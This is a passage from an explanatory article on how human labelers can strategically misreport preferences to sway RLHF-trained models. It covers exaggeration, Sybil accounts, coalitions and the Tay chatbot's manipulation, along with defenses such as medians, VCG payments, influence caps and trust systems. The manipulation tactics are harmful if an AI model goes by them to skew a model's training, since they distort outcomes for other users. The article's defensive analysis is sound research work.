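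Suppose one labeler cares only about warmth and another cares only about precision. Style A scores 1/2 on both features, and style B scores 3/4 on warmth and 0 on precision. If both labelers are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 3/4, so the developer picks A. But the first labeler can choose replies as if they disliked precision as much as they like warmth. A then appears to be worth 0 to that labeler, which lowers its total to 1/2, so the developer picks B. The first labeler's true satisfaction rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the other's falls from 1/2 to 0.

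This lie works against a method that maximizes total satisfaction. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to maximize the satisfaction of the worst-off labeler.

A similar lie can eliminate almost all of the labelers' total satisfaction. Suppose ten labelers each get 0.1 units of satisfaction from style A, and an eleventh gets none. Style B gives the eleventh labeler 0.01 and the others nothing, but it also contains many semicolons, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeler chooses replies as if semicolons mattered enormously, B looks slightly better overall, and choosing it reduces true total satisfaction from 1 to 0.01.

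### The limit on strategyproof methods

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that preventing all such lies can greatly reduce welfare. With $k$ labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case, however many labels it collects.

The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes a reply, and each voter becomes a labeler who values their favorite at 1, their second choice at almost 1 and the rest at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that if at least three candidates can win and voters may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof rule without chance is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favorite always wins. If the rule may use chance, it can also pick the dictator at random or limit the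 outcome to a fixed pair of candidates.

Suppose ten labelers have ten different favorites but the same second choice. That shared choice is worth almost 10 in total, while any one person's favorite is worth only about 1, so choosing a dictator by lot still yields only about 1. Limiting the outcome to a fixed pair of replies doesn't help either, because both may be worthless to everyone.

The theorem assumes that people could rank the results in any order, so it doesn't apply to the median on the humor scale. On that scale, someone who wants 7 won't prefer 3 to 5.

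### A median of labelers' weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a method that does better under extra assumptions. It estimates each labeler's weights from that person's choices, with a margin of error, and then takes the median weight for each feature across labelers. It considers every set of medians that fits the margins of error and picks the model whose worst result across those sets is best.

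If the method had the exact reported weights, every labeler would do best to report honestly. The model would turn each feature up as far as possible if its median weight was positive and down as far as possible if it was negative, so the labelers would in effect decide the direction by majority vote. A labeler who likes warmth couldn't reverse a negative median by claiming to like warmth even more.

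With a limited number of labels, estimation errors leave some room for manipulation. With probability at least $1-\delta$, labeler $i$ can gain no more than

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\kappa_i$ is larger when the pairs shown to that labeler reveal less about how the model might behave. Four times as many labels therefore roughly halve the possible gain. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a similar measure of coverage, the welfare lost when everyone is honest is at most about

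$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The first term shrinks as more labelers join, but the second grows unless each labeler also labels more pairs. With ten times as many labelers, each must label a hundred times as many pairs to keep the second term the same. Paid annotators might label that many, but users who leave an occasional thumbs-up won't.

The method's guarantees also require that satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features and that the developer can set each feature independently. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe the second condition as a rectangular set of attainable policies. It fails for brevity and detail, because a reply can't have the most of both. Each labeler's pairs must also cover the whole range of possible behavior. A developer can arrange this for annotators, but not for ordinary users, who choose their own prompts.

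The first term is also based on the assumption that the median weight approaches the average as more labelers join. This is true if preferences are spread evenly around the average, but not if a minority feels strongly. If 90 labelers give a feature a weight of −1 and ten give it +20, the average is +1.1 and the median is −1. Recruiting more labelers in the same proportions won't change either number.

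### Choosing between two replies or among many

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's labels instead of estimating each person's weights. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that pooling is safer than one might expect in a simple setting where the model chooses between two replies at a time, labelers' preferences are again weighted sums of features, and the training questions resemble those the model gets in use. On average, the pooled model affects people exactly as if it answered each question by copying a randomly chosen labeler.

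If labelers always pick the reply they prefer, this method is strategyproof, because a label records only which reply is better, so they can't exaggerate. But labelers whose choices vary can still exaggerate. Someone who would honestly pick the first reply 73% of the time has more influence if they pick it every time.

A chatbot also chooses among far more than two possible replies. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes earlier research in which pooled comparisons work like a *Borda count* when the reward model has no information about why labelers disagree. In a Borda count, each voter gives a reply one point for every other reply they rank below it. Suppose three people rank four replies A, B, C, D, and two rank them B, A, C, D. A wins by 13 points to 12. If one of the two who prefer B moves A to the bottom, A drops to 11 and B wins.

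A better rule for combining rankings won't fully solve this. In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) studies rules that combine several rankings into one, assuming that people want the result to order as many pairs as possible the way they do. With four or more options, no such rule can treat voters equally, respect unanimous preferences, and be strategyproof, meaning that no voter can ever gain by misreporting. Lederer found the proof by computer and verified it with a proof assistant.

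### Giving accurate labelers more weight

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose adjusting each labeler's influence over time. Labelers state how likely it is that the first reply in each pair is better. The developer combines their answers, trains the model, and later learns from customers which replies were in fact better. It then updates labeler $i$'s weight:

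$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t\left(1-\alpha\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat p_{ij}-p_j)^2\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of pairs in the round, $\hat p_{ij}$ is the stated probability for pair $j$, and $p_j$ is 1 if customers preferred the first reply and 0 if not. The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty for errors.

A labeler who believes the first reply has a 70% chance of being better expects a squared error of 0.21 if they report 70%, and 0.30 if they report 100%. With $\alpha$ = 0.1 and many such pairs in each round, a labeler who always exaggerates this way has about 40% of an honest labeler's weight after 100 rounds. Hao and Duan prove that honesty maximizes a labeler's expected weight, and that the combined answers become nearly as accurate, on average, as the best single labeler's.

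The median fails in this model because labelers want influence for its own sake. Each labeler wants the developer to use their answer, so they try to guess where the middle will be. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider it more realistic that people care about the final model. The annotator who lies about only ten pairs a week could earn weight by answering the other 990 honestly and use it on those ten.

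The method also needs a later verdict on which reply was better. For questions of taste, that verdict is whichever reply most customers liked, so the method gives less weight to honest labelers with unusual needs, much as they lose money under peer prediction. Hao and Duan tested their method only with simulated labelers, and they generated both the labelers' preferences and the correct answers at random.

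### Charging for influence

Economists have a general method, the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) rule, for getting honest reports from people who share a decision. Participants say how much each option is worth to them, and the option with the highest total wins. Each participant then pays for the loss that their report causes the others.

Suppose three hospitals share one model and must agree on its style:

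| Hospital | Preferred style | Value of getting it | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Formal | $60,000 | $0 |
| B | Casual | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| C | Casual | $30,000 | $10,000 |

Casual wins by $80,000 to $60,000. Without hospital B, formal would have won and the other two hospitals would have received $60,000 in value instead of $30,000, so B pays the $30,000 difference. Hospital A could make formal win by claiming it is worth $90,000, but A would then owe $80,000 for something it values at $60,000.

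Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply a version of this rule to groups that jointly pay for fine-tuning. They show that groups can nearly always gain by misstating their preferences if there are no payments, but that the payments make it best for each group to report both its preferences and its size honestly. In tests with Llama-2, a small language model from Meta, one group wanted harmless replies and another wanted humor. A group that exaggerated its preferences got a model it liked better, but the extra charge outweighed the benefit.

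To calculate each group's charge exactly, the developer has to train another model without that group. This is expensive with three hospitals and impossible with a million users. Sun and colleagues suggest using models saved partway through training instead, but this weakens the guarantee of honesty.

People also have to express their preferences in money. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, make this easier by estimating each person's costs from comparisons between pairs of options. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. Their main example is paying households, which already receive electricity bills, to shift their use.

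Chatbot users don't expect to be charged for clicking a thumbs-up, and might stop giving feedback if they were. Charging by stated value would also give wealthy users more say over a model that everyone uses. VCG payments therefore suit business customers who share a model much better than they suit the public.

### Assistants that learn by watching several people

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies an assistant that watches several people act, infers what they want and then acts for all of them. The Gibbard theorem applies here too, because people can demonstrate false preferences, for example by avoiding something as if they disliked it much more than they do. Fickinger and colleagues built a program that, for one common learning method, quickly finds the false demonstration that most benefits the person giving it, so the difficulty of working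 out a good lie is little protection.

One proposed remedy is to learn from actions that matter to the people who take them. Consider three voters and three options, where one voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the other two have voted for this voter's second and third choices, an honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 on average. Voting for the second choice instead secures 0.4, a gain of 0.07. But if voters must also use the option they vote for themselves for a day, this voter loses 0.1 by using the second choice instead of the first, which outweighs the gain. In this kind of vote, the share of possible preferences that can give someone a reason to lie falls from a third to a ninth.

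Honesty is always people's best strategy if they care enough about the direct results of their own actions. Cursor's users come closest to meeting this condition when they keep its code in a real project. Clicking a thumbs-up has almost no direct result. In an earlier version of the paper, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) add that this protection against misreporting weakens the longer the assistant acts afterwards. A chatbot may act on its training for months.

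One of Fickinger and colleagues' examples is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks by sending it many extreme messages. If they had had to give something up to send a message, they might have sent fewer and less extreme ones. The other methods described so far address only exaggeration.

### Many accounts and coalitions

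A strategyproof rule depends on each person reporting only once. On the humor scale, the person who wants 7 can open four extra accounts and answer 7 from each. The median then rises from 5 to 7, even though every answer is a true preference. Computer scientists call this a *Sybil attack*.

Payments don't necessarily stop a reporter from using false names. If hospital A registers under two names and each claims that formal is worth $90,000, formal wins by $180,000 to $80,000. Either claim alone would have been enough, so neither causes a loss by itself, and the hospital pays nothing. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) reports a proof that, in auctions, VCG withstands false names only when the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts.

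Real people can get a similar result by forming a coalition. In the example of explanation, examples and warnings, two of the three people can agree to ask for half explanation and half examples. The medians then match their request, so both get closer to what they want and the third person gets no warnings. But if all three agreed to ask for a third of each, the reply would no longer be empty and all of them would be better off.

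One defense is to require more than a simple majority for any change. If 20 of 100 accounts are fake, a change supported by more than 60 accounts must have the backing of most real users, because more than 40 of those supporters must come from the 80 real accounts. The required threshold rises with the share of fakes, and once fakes exceed a third of the accounts, even unanimous real users can't reach it on their own. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes a voting system with the same limit. If a developer used such a rule, it would make it harder for campaigns to change the model's current behavior, but also harder for real users to get its faults fixed.

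### Limiting each person's influence

A developer can also cap how far any one account can move the result. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, designed such a cap for websites where most items receive few ratings. The ordinary median fails there because a single liar decides the score of any item that nobody else has rated. Their alternative picks the score $z$ that minimizes

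$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_i |z-\theta_i|$$

where $\theta_i$ is person $i$'s rating. The sum alone would give the median, and the first term pulls the score towards zero. No account can move the score by more than $L$, so $F$ false accounts can move it by at most $F \times L$. With $L$ = 1, one rating of 10 on an otherwise unrated item gives a score of 1, and it takes ten such ratings to reach 10. A thousand honest ratings of 10 still give 10, even if 30 false accounts answer −10.

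This would help with replies about obscure companies, which few people rate. But it limits accounts rather than people, so the developer also has to make extra accounts hard to get.

*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes how Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos, assigns trust to its users. Users get full trust if their email address comes from an organization that doesn't hand out addresses freely, such as the World Health Organization. They can vouch for others, but the more people they vouch for, the less trust each receives. Vouching for one person gives that person 0.13 of a vote, while vouching for 100 fake accounts gives those accounts a combined total of about 0.76 of a vote.

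Tournesol gives insufficiently trusted users some extra votes, but caps these on each video at two plus a tenth of the trusted users' total. If 20 fully trusted people and 1,000 fake accounts rate a video, the fake accounts share four votes out of 24, or 17%. Ratings that users keep private count half as much as public ones, because outsiders can't check them.

An AI developer could similarly give each verified person a fixed total weight in the training data. Someone who left ten hearts a day would then count no more than someone who left one a week. But verification discourages people who need anonymity, such as an employee reporting a fault in their own company's chatbot.

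### The price for sincere minorities

A cap limits a small group with a good reason to feel strongly just as much as it limits a campaign. If five patients with a rare disease are the only people to rate a reply about it, and all give it 10, the cap of $L$ = 1 holds its score to 5, the same score it would get from five fake accounts.

Majority votes have a similar effect. Copying a randomly chosen labeler gives a minority some influence, but it ignores how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this can lose almost all the possible welfare if a few people care a lot about something that most others mildly oppose. They found only limited losses in four real datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. But among 2,387 people who had compared chatbot replies, some would have been worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

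Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to set a minimum level of welfare for everyone. In effect, the developer gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. On the chatbot data, this protected the people who would have been harmed but lowered average welfare, and higher minimums lowered it more.

A floor gives people a reason to exaggerate again, because those who claim to suffer more get more weight. A developer could reserve the extra weight for harms it can check, such as a dangerous dose that the model recommended to people with a particular disease. A doctor can judge whether the dose is dangerous without knowing what the patient prefers. But someone who sincerely finds the model's jokes painful would not get the extra weight, because they have no such evidence to offer.
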